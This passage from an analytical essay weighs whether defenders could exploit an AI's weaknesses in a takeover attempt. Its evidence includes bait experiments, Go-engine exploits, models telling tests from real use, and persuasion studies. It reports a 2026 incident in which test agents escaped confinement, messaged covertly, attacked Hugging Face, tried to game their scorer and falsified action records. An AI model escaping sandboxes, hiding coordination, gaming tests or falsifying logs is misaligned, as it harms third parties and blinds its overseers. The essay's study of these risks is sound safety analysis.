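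Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, in three versions of the service:

| What the agent found at the leak | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak, while the bait added a reliable way to identify attackers. The sample is small, so a model that never succeeded in 20 attempts might still succeed up to about 16% of the time. Ghifiardi used much smaller models than the best models of 2026 and told the agent where to look, so a stronger agent that could choose its own targets might behave differently.

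As noted earlier, defenders who know about a gap may not be able to create the situation that exposes it when they need to. In Go they can, because KataGo has to answer every move. In Ghifiardi's first trial, the agent had no need to go near the decoys. The bait worked once it was placed where the agent was already going, which required the defender to know the agent's goal and how it would pursue it.

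Baits can also catch the wrong AI. In a later trial, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key, but it found the fake one, used it instead, and was cut off. People who relied on AI systems to defend them would have to worry that such tricks could fool their own systems as easily as the attacker's.

### Copies, practice and cheap defeats

The people who found reliable gaps had a copy of the system, or at least long access to it, and could fail many times without much harm. Wang and colleagues' program lost almost all its early games against KataGo. Those losses used up only electricity, and KataGo remained just as easy to exploit because the copy did not change between games. The poker professionals had less of both advantages, because they had no copy of Libratus and it learned from the hands they won.

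A copy of an AI system goes out of date if the system keeps learning. An attack that Wang and colleagues trained on one version of KataGo often did poorly against another. Their ring attack won only about 6% of games against Leela Zero, a different Go program that it was not trained against. But Pelrine, who understood why the ring worked, also beat Leela Zero with it. A defender who understands why a system makes a mistake may be able to exploit the same mistake in another system without having a copy of it, even where a memorised trick would fail.

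An AI company would have a copy of its own system, and could in principle let thousands of people and programs attack it for months. Outsiders might have no more access than the poker professionals had. If the system had taken steps to avoid scrutiny, or had changed itself since anyone last copied it, even the company might have about as little access as outsiders.

People resisting a real attempt to take control can count less on surviving a loss, because they might not get a second try. Shin lost the first game, changed his opening and won the next two, but he would have lost a one-game match.

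People would therefore have to do most of the searching for weaknesses beforehand, on a copy of the AI, with nothing at stake. That worked with KataGo because a Go program plays the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. An AI that could tell a test from the real contest might not make the same mistakes in both.

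## Which side models the other better and sooner

The passivity objection holds only if people can understand an AI before they have to stop it. The researchers who beat KataGo could study it for as long as they liked. People facing a system that was already acting against them would have limited time to study it, and it might be studying them too.

### Reading the machine

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* that people start with a large advantage. According to Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, their central claim is that developers should be able to control a neural network better than societies control people. Societies bring most people up to behave well without being able to see inside anyone's head, whereas developers can read and change all of a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.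 In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), Pope says that AI is "a lot easier to control than people are". Steven Byrnes, a more pessimistic researcher, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that the two put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

This argument is mainly about training a system to behave well in the first place, but the same access would also help people find a system's gaps. Unlike a general studying a rival, they can start a thousand copies from exactly the same state, change one word of what each copy reads, and compare the results.

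But people can have a network's weights without understanding them. Researchers can work out some of what happens inside it, but slowly, and defenders would need the answer before the contest. Bowkis adds that even a small failure rate would be serious in a very powerful system, and that even well-brought-up people sometimes take bribes.

Control over training also helps only if developers notice what they are teaching. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken. Training sometimes rewarded this behavior. OpenAI had set the rewards and kept the records, but found the pattern only when it looked back after a serious incident.

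A copy also isn't always available. After that incident, which involved an attack on another company, outside investigators could not question the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had locked the model's weights away as a sensible precaution, but this prevented the experiments that Belrose and Pope's argument relies on.

An AI can't copy a government and rerun it, but its training data includes a large share of what people have written about themselves, including psychology textbooks, military histories and accounts of famous frauds. Moctezuma's sages could find nothing about the Spaniards in their records. An AI would instead have too much to sort through, and a good deal of it describes what people intend to do or think they ought to do rather than what they actually do.

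### Telling a test from the real thing

Rerunning a system teaches people less if it behaves differently when it thinks they are testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random example from a test as more test-like than a random example from real use. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83%, and people scored 92%. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better.

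In the earlier calculation, defenders who ran 50 tests had a 64% chance of finding a gap in an AI that was wrong 2% of the time. If the AI recognises four in five of those tests and makes no mistakes in them, only the other ten can reveal a gap, and the defenders' chance of finding one falls to 18%.

But an AI can deliberately avoid a mistake only if it recognises it as one. KataGo would have lost its ring of stones even if someone had told it that the game was a test. Recognising tests is much more useful for hiding a system's goals than for hiding its mistakes. It is therefore a bigger problem for developers checking whether a system is trustworthy than for defenders looking for gaps, although a system that became very cautious under test might still avoid the situations that would expose its gaps.

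A test can also mislead people when the system is hiding nothing. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the computers around it during one hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. Someone who had studied the model in only one setting could have been badly wrong about the other.

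### Guessing what a machine will choose

Experiments on how people predict AI opponents are still rare. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a number-guessing game for money. Each of three players picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player should pick about 33. But if the others work this out too, she should pick about 22. The same reasoning continues down to zero, where no player can do better by changing only their own number.

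The average choice was 29 against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Most of those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason all the way to zero.

In fact, both models had chosen 50. If a student picks x and both models pick 50, the number to aim for is:

target = 2/9 × (100 + x)

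When a student picked 23, the target was about 27, so the student missed by 4 and the models missed by 23. Even a student who picked zero was slightly closer than the models. Any number below 50 won, so misjudging the models did not hurt these students. If the models had played better and chosen zero, a student who underestimated them and picked 29 would have lost.

Overestimating the AI might do more harm in a real contest than in this game, because defenders who assume that it has no gaps won't look for any. The students who reasoned best were more likely than the others to choose zero against the models. Four of the eleven students who chose zero, including three of the best reasoners, expected the models to cooperate and share the prize, although players in this game gain nothing as a group by cooperating. For a defender, wrongly expecting an AI to cooperate would be a much worse mistake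 than overestimating how clever it is.

The experiment used models from 2023, and the students played once, without learning how they had done. They also played against people first, so some may have been getting better at the game. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session where the human version of this game came first, the difference between the averages shrank to about four points, which could be due to chance. The result shows how people guess about an opponent they have never met. Defenders who had studied an AI for months should do better.

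### Debaters against a faster writer

There is much more evidence about how well AI systems influence people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes.

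The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The best could win £1,000, and many also earned more per conversation if they were more persuasive. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

| Human persuaders | How many | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
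|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI slowed to human speed | 43 | 0.0 |

The coaching is the closest thing here to a test of the passivity objection. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Few defenders would have better access to an opponent. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

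The debaters matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages as short as theirs, and as slowly. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It fitted about 37 checkable claims into a conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, and the people being persuaded could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

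This is some evidence that a crude world model can be enough. Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say, and it did not need a subtle understanding of each listener. The debaters could see how it was winning but could not write fast enough to copy it.

But they were trying to match the AI, whereas defenders would be trying to stop it. The listeners weren't the AI's opponents either, since they had agreed to a conversation and had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy. A bank clerk who has been told that an AI may try to talk her into making a payment has more reason to resist, and she can end the conversation.

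The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the human persuaders' effect had disappeared by then. The fading would matter a great deal to an AI that needed lasting public support, but very little to one that needed a single person to do something once. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised the average gift by about 21p, while professional fundraisers who had collected for the same charity raised it by about 7p.

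One answer is to use other AI systems to resist persuasion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes the view of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects people to have AI assistants at least as clever as any system trying to persuade them. The assistants would block persuasive attacks much as a filter blocks junk mail. They could read as fast as the attacker writes, which would remove the advantage that beat the debaters. People would then have to judge their assistants correctly as well as the attacker.

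### What the defenders noticed

Several incidents in 2026, none of them an attempt at takeover, show how quickly organisations notice AI agents doing things they shouldn't. In the largest, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, investigated with help from Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

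The main part of the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The table shows what people knew before and after it, and is based mostly on OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test | They decided the test need not stop |
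| 5 July | After a shared service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it | They shut it down and blocked the routes the agents had used |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alarm at OpenAI | Staff began an investigation |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked the two companies' cases | OpenAI told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

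OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to get from the first sighting to the right conclusion, even though it owned the computers, had the agents' records and could have switched them off at any time. It accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

The response on 5 July was quick and competent, but it dealt with what the agents had already done. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to send each other messages and were reaching the internet again. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of its response had not yet grasped that the agents were communicating, or how much it mattered. They could block the old routes, but they had little reason to expect the agents to find new ones.

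Hugging Face had no warning, and in some ways it did better. It noticed the intrusion within days with the help of AI, then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this review took hours instead of the usual days. The first models the company tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so it used a model it could run on its own machines.

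But the security company Kaspersky, which sells protection against such attacks, says Hugging Face missed an opportunity to respond. According to its *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Hugging Face's defences stopped many attempts over several days, but nobody reacted, and the agents kept trying until something worked. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

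Another case took longer still. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the agents gained access.

### A mistake that nobody could use

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a large gap in their world model. Some of their tasks were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, and they tried to get the automatic scorer to mark these as passed anyway. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers it would accept. But a research paper they had read about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. According to METR, OpenAI does not seem to have included any such check.

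The agents could therefore have cheated successfully straight away. Instead, they spent days looking for a way round a check that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked.

According to the passivity objection, defenders would exploit mistakes like this. Someone at OpenAI who had known about it could perhaps have planted false information about the scorer and caught the agents looking for it. But nobody knew, and the mistake made the agents more dangerous because it gave them a reason to attack a company that had nothing to do with their scores. Until defenders discover such a mistake, it only makes the AI harder to predict.

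The agents also seem to have achieved a lot without thinking much about people. Some wanted to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all from small trials. Whenever METR saw an agent explain why it wanted to do this, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not the staff. METR could not be sure it had found every false entry, so people who want to understand an AI from its records also have to check that the records are true.

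This is some evidence for the reply that an AI could ignore resistance, though only briefly and where few people were looking. OpenAI's staff stopped the tests within a day of understanding what was happening, and within a week they had shut down all training and use of the main model involved. The agents were still running on their developer's computers, so once the developer noticed them, it did not need to outwit them.

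### When understanding comes late

Working out afterwards what the agents had been thinking was slow. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August and used about $400,000 worth of computing. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. By contrast, more than 50 of the agents under investigation had found the message board within a few hours of the first message and were already dividing up the work.

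Defenders can shut a system down without a full investigation, but they need one to predict what it will try next, and the passivity objection depends on their being able to do that. In the earlier calculation, testing the AI beforehand cut its chance of success from 82% to 56%. If the test results arrive in time in only one case out of ten, the AI's chance of success is still 79%.

People who don't work out an opponent's methods until after an attack can only react to that attack, as the sperm whales did. They learn more from each attack than whales do and can tell everyone else within minutes, but this helps only against later attacks, if there are any.

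Experts also disagree about whether people would get another chance after an AI failure. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down arguments about AI from hundreds of podcast interviews. In their analysis, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each advance, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a failure of computer security but not from an existential catastrophe.

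The incidents of 2026 support LeCun in one respect, because the organisations recovered and improved their defences. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Both can be right, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no reason to hide from people for months or to prepare for being switched off.

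The delays in 2026 were not mainly due to the AI being too strange to understand. Staff saw the message board in May. OpenAI did not run the automatic review system from its commercial products during the tests. When it later ran the system on some of the agents' records, the system flagged many of their dangerous actions. Organisations can fix that sort of failure much more easily than they can learn to read a neural network.

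People can also take precautions that don't depend on understanding a particular opponent. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, a software maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected malicious code from an AI. Careful maintainers check code from strangers even when they don't know who sent it or why. One rejection is little evidence of how often such checks succeed. But somebody predicted long before this AI existed that someone would try to slip in bad code, and the check was in place before the first attempt.
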